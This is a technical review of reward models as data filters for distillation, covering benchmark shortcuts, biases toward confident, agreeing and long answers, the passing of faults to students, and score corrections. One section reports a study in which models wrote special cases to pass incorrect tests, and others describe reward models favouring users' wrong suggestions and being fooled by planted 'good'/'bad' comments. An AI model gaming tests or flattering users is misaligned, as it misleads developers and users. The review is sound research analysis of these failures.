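
| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 61.9 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
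| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | about 25 | 50 | 50 |

ArmoRM scores very well on RewardBench but not much better than chance on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, which gives a score a sampling error of roughly 3 points, so ArmoRM probably does beat chance there. The first generation of Skywork models is only slightly better than ArmoRM on these two tests, while the second is much better.

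These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a filter would work. Suppose half of a teacher's responses to a prompt are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed with the same spread. Under best-of-5, a reward model that ranks the correct response higher in 60.6% of mixed pairs would then keep a correct response 61% of the time. At 83.4%, the figure for the best V2 model in the table, it would do so 83% of the time. A perfect verifier would reach 97%, failing only when all five responses are wrong.

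Accuracy also varies by subject. In PPE, Frick and colleagues found that ArmoRM picked the right response in 71% of maths pairs, 66% of general-knowledge pairs and only 54% of coding pairs. On code, the first Skywork 8B model got 52% and a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel got 31%. If, as its name suggests, the baseline scores longer responses higher, always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time, much more often than either reward model.

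Reward models are also weak at judging whether a response follows precise instructions. On that part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report accuracies of 37.5% for Skywork's 27B v0.2 model and 66.3% for the Llama-based V2 model, where guessing gives 25%. The V2 model scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety. So even a strong reward model will often let through a response that ignores a stated constraint, an error that a few lines of code could catch.

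Language models that reason before judging can do better still on subjects such as coding, where working through a problem helps to check the answer. They can do worse on knowledge questions, because reasoning doesn't help to recall a fact. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting averaged 86.2%. It judged every coding pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the Llama-based V2 model, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, compared with 76.6% for V2.

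The Llama-based V2 model still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. They measured its accuracy at 89.4%, compared with its official score of 84.1%. The gap seems to come from how the results are averaged. The official score weights the six domains equally, while pooling all the prompts gives more weight to the large, easy domains and produces a score of about 89%.

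The second part of PPE uses users' votes between two chat models' responses, and it provides a little of the missing evidence on languages other than English. ArmoRM agreed with 60.6% of the votes overall, and with 59% to 66% in Korean, Japanese, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Italian. The votes are preferences rather than checked answers, and some of the samples are small, but they show no sharp drop in agreement outside English.

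### Why gains on RewardBench did not carry over

Across 31 open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that higher RewardBench scores generally went with higher scores on other benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes fell. The smallest V2 model in the table is 5 points behind ArmoRM on RewardBench but about 8 points ahead of it on both PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, which means many of the apparent advances were variations on the same approach.

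A shortcut in the test explains some of this. In every RewardBench maths pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model can therefore gain points on RewardBench by learning which format goes with the correct solution.

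Frick and colleagues also trained language models using reward models' choices. Each of nine reward models scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used the top-scoring responses as the chosen ones in preference pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons, then cast 12,190 votes on the models' responses. Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models that users rated lower. The model trained with ArmoRM's choices was rated 1189, the untrained original 1178, and the two trained with the first Skywork models 1176 and 1173. Each rating has a margin of about 9 points, so none of these differences is certain, and results from DPO may not carry over to SFT. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a few extra points on RewardBench lead to a better model.

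RewardBench 2 seems to be a better guide for choosing a filter. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each select the best of 16 responses from one chat model, on seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, factual accuracy was the best predictor of that quality. The 113 models range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The researchers also graded the selected responses without training a student on them.

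### Hedged answers

None of these benchmarks tests correctness separately from confidence. Fein and colleagues did, using questions from four datasets of maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They worded each answer in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", and used each wording with both the correct X and an incorrect one. Ideally, a reward model would score the direct correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged incorrect answer and the direct incorrect answer.

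Across five reward models, hedging the correct answer reduced how often it outscored a direct incorrect answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. With the Llama-based V2 model, the correct answer scored higher about 73% of the time when it was direct and 46% when it was hedged. On maths questions, the hedged correct answer scored higher only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the same model scored the hedged answer above the direct one in at most 10% of cases on any dataset.

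| Reward model | Points lost when the correct answer is hedged | Scores a user's wrong suggestion highest | Effect of answer order in maths (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | 63.3% | 37.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 4.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 7.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1 8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 18.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 24.3 |

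DeBERTa loses the least only because it was already close to chance. The one real exception to the pattern is on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where AllenAI's model scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one 62.6% of the time.

These answers are one sentence long, and the hedge takes up half of it. The effect is probably smaller in a real pool of candidates, where a hedge might be one clause in several paragraphs that also give reasons, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

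An invented example shows how the preference would work in a filter. A teacher answers the question "Which is the largest moon in the Solar System?" three times. The correct answer is Ganymede, but the teacher isn't certain. Suppose the reward model adds 0.8 for a correct answer and 1.5 for a direct one:

| Response | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The largest moon is Titan." | No | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
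| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Ganymede." | Yes | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be Titan." | No | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Best-of-3 and a threshold of 1.0 both keep the first response. Fine-tuning then makes the student more likely to write "The largest moon is Titan". One such example may do little harm if the student's pretraining data mentioned Ganymede many times. A pattern shared by thousands of kept responses is a larger risk. If the filter removes hedged answers whether they are right or wrong, the student gets almost no examples of how to express doubt, and learns to answer directly even on questions it can't answer reliably.

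If the teacher had also written "It's Ganymede", that response would have scored 2.3 and ranked first. The preference for directness doesn't reduce accuracy when the teacher answers correctly and directly, but it does the most harm on questions where the teacher's uncertainty is justified, because direct answers to those questions are rarely correct.

Fein and colleagues also added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. High confidence should score best mainly on questions that the reward model gets right. The rank correlation between the best-scoring label and the reward model's correctness was 0.35 for the Llama-based V2 model, 0.18 for the Qwen3 8B version and about zero for DeBERTa. The best of these models therefore reward confidence somewhat more where it is justified, but the correlation is weak.

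### A user's wrong suggestion

Many real prompts contain the user's own guess. To test its effect, Fein and colleagues took the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest and added "I think the answer is X" to the prompt, with an incorrect X. Agreeing with the user then scored highest on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the model. Each model had scored the correct option highest on these questions before the guess was added, so a lack of information doesn't explain the errors.

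The rates also vary by subject. The Llama-based V2 model scored the wrong suggestion highest on 51% of maths questions but on 12% of PlausibleQA questions.

Agreement with the user may not explain all of this. When the user suggested the correct answer instead, the same V2 model scored it highest only 89% of the time, although it had ranked all of these answers first without a suggestion. Adding a suggestion can therefore lower the correct answer's ranking even when the suggestion is right. Agreement better explains the results for AllenAI's model, which scored the user's answer highest 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong.

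In a distillation pipeline, this matters for prompts such as "I think my code fails because of the loop, can you fix it?" If the loop is fine, some of the teacher's responses will say so and others will rewrite it anyway. A filter that favours agreement would keep more of the rewrites, and the student would learn to accept the user's diagnosis. However, the tests use short answers to fixed-option questions, and a teacher that explains why the user is mistaken gives the reward model more information than a bare "The answer is Y".

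### The order of the options

Fein and colleagues also listed the options in the prompt ("The answer is either W, X, Y or Z") and moved the correct one from first place to last. On maths questions, this changed accuracy by 4 to 37 points. The four newer models were more accurate when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa was more accurate when it came last. The effect was usually much smaller outside maths. For the Llama-based V2 model, it was 24.3 points in maths and at most 3.1 points in the other three datasets.

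Most distillation prompts don't list possible answers, so the order of answers should affect few of them. It could matter for prompts that ask for a choice between named products or plans, where the first one mentioned might have an advantage.

### Small edits and adversarial text

Another way to test whether a score depends on content is to change the wording and keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench items, usually to both responses in a pair, so the better one should still score higher. Some edits are harmless templates, such as extra quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise with typos, paraphrases or a round trip through Spanish. A third group is adversarial. For example, one edit adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the incorrect one.

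All ten reward models and judges tested lost accuracy, including both v0.2 Skywork models, and some fell below 50% on the adversarial edits. Among the seven ordinary reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on the same edits and also reports large drops after minor changes.

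Paraphrases are the most relevant of these edits for a filter, because two samples from one teacher are often close to paraphrases of each other. Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model, and paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by about 5 points on chat and 12 on safety, while the other edits lowered it by an average of 16 on chat and 9 on safety. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning and deserved a different ranking. Few teachers would label their own correct code "bad", so the adversarial results apply more to deliberate tampering with the data than to ordinary filtering.

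The opposite test changes the meaning but keeps the wording almost the same. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, which uses inserted factual errors, as a test of this kind. Even when the two responses had matching styles, ArmoRM scored the worse one higher in more than a quarter of RM-Bench's pairs. Reward models can therefore be too sensitive to phrasing and not sensitive enough to changes in fact.

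Wu and colleagues also found edits that left the ranking mostly intact but changed the scores drastically. A threshold filter could therefore keep an answer but discard a reworded version of it.

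## How the filter's errors pass to students and to later reward models

A reward model's errors can affect a student in three ways. If a flaw raises the score, it becomes more common in the kept responses than in the teacher's output. If a flaw doesn't change the score, it stays about as common. And if some good kind of response scores too low, the student gets too few examples of it.

To demonstrate any of these effects, a researcher would have to trace one trait from the scores to the kept responses to the student, and train a control student on data without that trait. Nobody seems to have done this for text with a learned reward model. The closest evidence comes from a reward used in reinforcement learning and from filters that used rules or a judge. The effects on later reward models trained on an earlier one's labels are better documented.

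### Goblins: a habit that a reward favoured

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's chat models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

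OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with those words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them.

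The next step resembles distillation, because OpenAI reuses model outputs as SFT data. It found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The audit shows that the reward favoured these words. The SFT data plausibly caused the later habit, but this is an inference, because OpenAI describes no version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples. Reinforcement learning can also amplify a habit far more than one pass of selection can.

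Magpie's standard filter provides some evidence that a filter's preferences can pass to students through SFT alone. Its last step keeps the longest answers, and students trained on the filtered data gained more in ordinary win rate than in length-controlled win rate, as expected if they learned to write longer answers. But the preference for length was a deliberate rule, so this doesn't show that students pick up a reward model's own biases.

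### Floating objects: a flaw that the checker missed

The November 2026 image-distillation study by Wang and colleagues used a box checker that accepted floating objects as "on top of" others, and it traced how this flaw passed to the student.

The flaw came from the teacher, an image model trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of box rule. The model scored 94.0 on a test of physical contact before that training and 77.3 after it. Wang and colleagues had Gemini audit 119 of the teacher's "on top of" pictures that the box checker had accepted, and Gemini flagged 40 as showing floating objects.

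To separate the checker's effect from the teacher's, they tested two sources of pictures with each of two checkers. The stricter checker also used Gemini to confirm that the objects touched. It raised the students' contact accuracy from 84.2 to 89.9 with the teacher's pictures but made almost no difference (−0.2) with the base model's. The box checker also did no harm with a different teacher, Qwen-Image, which rarely drew floating objects.

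Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the 119 strictly checked pictures with floating ones that the box checker had accepted:

| Share of the 119 pictures replaced | Share of the whole training set | Student's contact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.9 |
| 28% | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 55% | 6.5% | 81.8 |
| 82% | 9.8% | 76.1 |

The first 3.3% accounts for 5.8 of the 13.8 points lost. The students' main score, for positions and counting, changed by at most one point, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the loss.

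The box checker barely changed how common the flaw was. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, students trained on box-checked pictures scored 86.0 for contact, compared with 87.2 for students trained on the teacher's first attempts. A filter that selects pictures roughly independently of a flaw should give about this result.

The mechanism should carry over to text, because SFT trains a student to reproduce whatever its examples contain, but the effect may differ in size. A reward model gives a graded score that responds at least partly to many kinds of error, whereas the box checker applied one fixed rule and could not detect contact. The training set was also small and narrow, with 1,000 prompts from one family of templates. At the highest dose, 82% of the examples of "on top of" were wrong, and few errors in a varied text dataset would affect such a large share of the examples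 of one skill. The study used three training runs per condition for these tests, and models rather than people judged the pictures.

One feature of the study does have a close parallel in text, where developers train many chat models with reward models before using them as teachers. If the filter's reward model misses the same faults as the one that trained the teacher, it will tend to let through the faults that this training encouraged. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

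The filter's own records wouldn't reveal such faults either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for reinforcement learning with a verifier. Suppose two possible answer keys disagree about which accepted responses are correct, but both are consistent with all of the verifier's output. Training would leave the same scores, probabilities and gradients under either key, so no program that reads only this record could tell which key was right. The same argument applies to a reward-model filter. Finding its errors takes outside information, such as Gemini's audit of the floating objects.

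### Subliminal learning: traits that leave no readable sign

A student can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. The teacher is told that it loves cats, for example, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, the student is more likely to say that its favourite animal is the cat.

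The teacher and student need to share a base model. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of one token in a network also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, and that these links differ between networks with different weights. A student that learns the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits would then also become more likely to say "cat".

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. At the rank that worked best with matching prompts, this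 rose to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to 12.9% when the test left it out. They found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but not in Llama 3.1.

The animal preference got through a strict format filter, and a reward model would probably miss it too, because the numbers contain no sign of the trait that a reader could recognise. But neither group scored the lists with a reward model, and lists of numbers are very different from ordinary teacher responses. The risk is smaller for developers who train all the weights or use a teacher with a different base model from the student's.

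Testing the student for a single trait may also understate how much it has changed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the training can make related traits more likely too, and that these traits form clusters.

### Honest code with dishonest reasoning

A filter that correctly judges final answers can still let through unwanted reasoning. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with coding problems that each came with one incorrect test case. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for a wrong one, and 28% of its responses did so. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions, using a language-model judge and then checking by hand, which left 146 examples.

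They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote special cases more often than the original, even though every solution in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, fine-tuning made the model cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. One response identified a test that gave the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20, discussed working around it, and then ended with a correct function.

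Among the other models, the examples increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. Every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it, so a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not train a student on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

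Any pipeline that gives the teacher special instructions but omits them from the student's prompts has the same structure. If the developers include the reasoning along with the answer in what the reward model scores, it could in principle give such responses a lower score. No one has tested whether ArmoRM or the Skywork models do so.

### Useful data that the filter removed

Most evidence that filters remove useful data comes from developers who later put some of it back. Meta revised hard coding examples that its judge had rejected, after benchmark results fell without them. After releasing the first Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues restored 20,000 carefully chosen Magpie preference pairs that they had discarded. RewardBench scores rose from 94.9 to 95.5 for the 8B model and from 96.3 to 96.8 for the 27B. So the discarded data contained some useful pairs, though the gains are small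 and Liu and colleagues could not rule out overfitting to the benchmark. They also used the pairs to train reward models, not students.

Filtering may also reduce variety. In the image study, a student trained on checked targets produced images that were only 79% as diverse within a prompt as the teacher's. But this compares the student with its teacher, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself.

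Fein and colleagues showed that reward models often score a correct but hedged answer below a confident wrong one, which implies that a filter would remove many correct, hedged answers. They did not train a student on the filtered data, and there is no evidence on whether such a student would express doubt less often.

### ArmoRM's labels in the first Skywork models

One reward model's influence on another is easier to trace, because Skywork published the source of each training label. ArmoRM's scores determined 59,539 (73%) of the 81,973 labels used to train the first Skywork reward models. People supplied 13,930, and GPT-4 supplied the remaining 8,504.

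For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model had written five responses. The one ArmoRM scored highest became the chosen response, and the lowest became the rejected one. Liu and colleagues then used the average of the two scores to decide which pairs to keep. An error in ArmoRM could therefore affect both a pair's label and its chance of selection.

Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from the 8B Llama model above those from the 70B models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM that probably arose because the larger models' responses were unlike its training data. To put the models in the order they expected, they subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B model's responses and 0.05 from the scores of the older 70B model's.

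| Model that wrote the responses | Pairs available | Subtracted from scores | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50,000 | 0 | 27,785 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98,000 | 0 | 29,682 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98,000 | 0.05 | 2,030 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98,000 | 0.1 | 42 |

These corrections are large for ArmoRM. By Nadaf's rough measure, its average score gap between a better and a worse response was 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the type of pair. Liu and colleagues write that the offsets worked well in practice but that they did not look for the best values.

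The 8B model may have scored higher because it wrote prompts that tend to get higher scores, rather than because ArmoRM was biased towards its responses. Each Llama model wrote its own prompts, and ArmoRM's scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by scoring both models' answers to the same prompts.

The offsets also couldn't correct any labels, because subtracting 0.1 from both scores in a pair lowers the pair's average but leaves their order unchanged. If ArmoRM had scored the worst of the five responses highest, and the pair was still selected, Skywork's model trained on the wrong label.

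The first Skywork models thus learned mostly from ArmoRM's judgements. It is less certain that they also learned its particular mistakes. ArmoRM and the first Skywork 8B model have similar weaknesses, such as near-chance accuracy on PPE's coding pairs, but this could also be because the questions are hard or because both models come from the Llama family. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model also depended more on style than ArmoRM did, so it was not simply a copy.

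A direct test would be to relabel the ArmoRM pairs by hand, retrain the model, and see whether it still made the same errors. Liu and colleagues came closest when they cut the dataset to 66,000 pairs by inspecting it manually and filtering it further with several language models. RewardBench scores rose by about 2.5 points for both model sizes. The increase suggests that some of the removed pairs had done harm, but it doesn't show how many of the bad labels came from ArmoRM.

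### Human checks in Skywork-V2

Skywork then used the corrected v0.2 dataset to start its second generation. ArmoRM had labelled about 71% of its roughly 77,000 pairs.

Liu and colleagues put these labeled pairs through V2's first-stage checks by people and language models. An ArmoRM error could still get through if the language models made the same mistake, and a reward model trained on it could then repeat it on millions of other pairs. But if people had corrected similar errors in the pairs they checked, the pipeline would use the reward model's mistakes on those pairs to find similar pairs and relabel them.

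Most of ArmoRM's errors on questions with checkable answers do not seem to have passed to the Llama-based V2 model. On PPE Correctness, ArmoRM ranks 39.4% of the pairs wrongly and V2 ranks 16.6% wrongly. Even if ArmoRM also made every one of V2's errors, V2 would be right on 58% of the pairs that ArmoRM gets wrong. This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human checking, because V2 also had far more training data.

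V2's remaining faults don't necessarily come from ArmoRM either. For example, V2 tends to score hedged answers too low, but so does the 2023 DeBERTa reward model, which is older than ArmoRM.

Other researchers, including Bharadwaj and colleagues, have trained directly on the v0.2 dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used it to train a comparison model for its own human-labelled dataset.

### Why agreement between related reward models proves little

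Many of the 16 closely related models in RewardBench's top 20 derive from a single base model, and Liu and colleagues cite their own first Skywork release for it. A developer who checks one top-20 model's score with another may therefore be using two closely related models.

FsfairX, which scored the original Magpie data, is an even closer relative of ArmoRM, because it supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. Its RewardBench results in RLHFlow's repository match those that Wang and colleagues give for the backbone in every category. Leaving aside constants, the two scores are

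$$r_{\text{FsfairX}} = w^{\top} f(x\oplus y), \qquad r_{\text{ArmoRM}} = v(x)^{\top} f(x\oplus y),$$

where $f$ is the same frozen network's output, $w$ is a fixed set of weights, and $v(x)$ combines ArmoRM's 19 objectives for the prompt. Both models therefore miss any difference that $f$ misses, but they can still disagree where $f$ does register one. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, ArmoRM was right 97.3% of the time and FsfairX 86.4%.

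The base model also affects a reward model's accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues) found that changing the base model could improve performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. The paper measured overall performance, not whether reward models with the same base make the same mistakes.

FsfairX started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), whose team assembled about 700,000 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues report that language models wrote roughly 90% of the responses and that more than half of the labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reward models from different developers can therefore share preferences that originated in OpenAI's models.

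Shared errors make agreement less informative. Suppose that two reward models each order 75% of pairs correctly, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between their errors:

| $\phi$ | Share of pairs on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 80.8% |
| 0.8 | 92.5% | 77.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 75.0% |

As the correlation rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At $\phi=1$, the second model adds no information. High agreement between ArmoRM and a Skywork model could mean that both are accurate or that both make the same errors. Their individual verdicts on PPE or JudgeBench pairs would show which, because the correct answers are known, but the published comparisons give only each model's overall accuracy.

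## Experiments on correcting a biased score

A developer who knows that a reward model has a bias can correct the score, or keep the score and change how the filter uses it. Researchers have tested corrections by measuring accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, by letting the corrected score choose among many responses to one prompt, and by training a model with it. The three main corrections for length have not all faced the same tests:

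| Correction | Fixed pairs | Best-of-64 selection | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe nulling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post-hoc calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes, with DPO |
| Length penalty | Yes | No | Yes, with DPO and reinforcement learning |

None of these experiments fine-tuned a student on a teacher's responses, so best-of-64 selection is the closest match to a distillation filter.

### Probe nulling

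Fein and colleagues developed probe nulling, which takes $h$, a reward model's internal state at the last token, and removes the part that separates, for example, long answers from short ones. They averaged $h$ over long versions of correct maths solutions and over short versions of the same solutions. The difference between the averages, scaled to a unit vector, is the probe $p$:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p .$$

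At $\alpha=1$, the setting for most of the tests, nulling removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. A Skywork score is $w^{\top}h+b$, so nulling has the same effect as replacing $w$ with $w-\alpha(w^{\top}p)\,p$. The corrected filter therefore takes no more compute to run than the original.

Nulling raised the rate at which the four newer reward models scored a padded correct maths solution above a wrong one. The gains ranged from 2.1 points for Skywork's Llama-based V2 model to 19.3 for AllenAI's. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point. The old DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been rewarding length rather than correct maths. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

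For the selection test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 responses to each prompt. Fein and colleagues built new probes for AlpacaEval from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of prompts. Nulling reduced the mean absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Nulling had little to correct in the newer models, whose scores already had almost no correlation with length on GSM8K.

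Nulling worked better against the penalty for hedging, cutting the average loss from hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to close to zero. But when a reward model ranked the correct answer first, it still usually scored the direct wording above the hedged one. The strength of the correction also matters. In the test with labels of low, medium or high confidence, full nulling raised the correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based model. At $\alpha=1.5$, the correlation was close to zero for both models.

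Nulling did not fix sycophancy. On a set of reasoning tasks, the Qwen3 8B model scored a user's wrong suggestion highest 36.5% of the time before nulling and 16.0% after. But useful agreement also fell. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong by itself, the model scored that answer highest 57.0% of the time before nulling and 16.8% after. On maths, AllenAI's model agreed with wrong suggestions more often after nulling (88.7%, up from 75.6%), and its useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

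A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained linear classifiers on the vectors $h$ and scored how well these separated two kinds of response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating long answers from short ones, and removing one direction brought most models close to chance. They scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating harmful agreement from useful agreement, even before any removal. Because no direction cleanly separates the two kinds of agreement, a linear correction tends to remove both. Other forms of sycophancy may be easier to correct. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a penalty based on a linear probe reduced sycophantic feedback under best-of-n selection.

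### Post-hoc calibration and its re-test

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without touching the network. They treat a score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, $r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the number of characters. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve $\hat r(\ell)$ to all the scores in a dataset and subtract it:

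$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(\ell).$$

The curve estimates the typical score at each length by fitting a straight line to the scores of the responses closest to that length, giving less weight to outliers and to responses further from that length. A response's calibrated score is how far its original score is above or below this estimate. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

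The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it also removes any advantage that longer answers earn by being more complete.

Huang and colleagues tested their calibration method on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The best variant, which applies a fixed length penalty before calibrating, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. They then took five responses that a chat model had written to each of about 60,000 instructions, calibrated the scores, and used DPO to train the same model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction. Calibration improved the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 7 for Gemma-2-9b-it. Simply subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character in the response achieved most of that gain.

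Fein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues, two overlapping teams, both report a re-test of calibration in the best-of-64 setting. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled, calibration reduced the mean absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended, but the result within prompts was different.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After nulling | After calibration | GSM8K accuracy, original | After nulling | After calibration |
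|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

The correlations in the table are for AlpacaEval. Among responses to the same prompt, all four newer models gave shorter ones higher scores after calibration. Three of these models had given longer ones higher scores before.

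An invented example shows how this can happen. Two prompts each have two responses, and the correction is a single straight line through all four scores:

| Response | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "osmosis", first | 100 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Define "osmosis", second | 200 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Plan a week in Kyoto, first | 500 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Plan a week in Kyoto, second | 600 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

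Most of the correlation between length and score comes from the difference between the prompts, since the travel plans are longer and score higher than the definitions. That difference makes the fitted line steep, so the correction subtracts about 0.48 points for every 100 words. The longer response to each prompt originally scored only 0.2 points higher than the shorter one, and it now scores lower. Best-of-2 would therefore pick the shorter response both times, even though the corrected scores have no correlation with length over the whole table.

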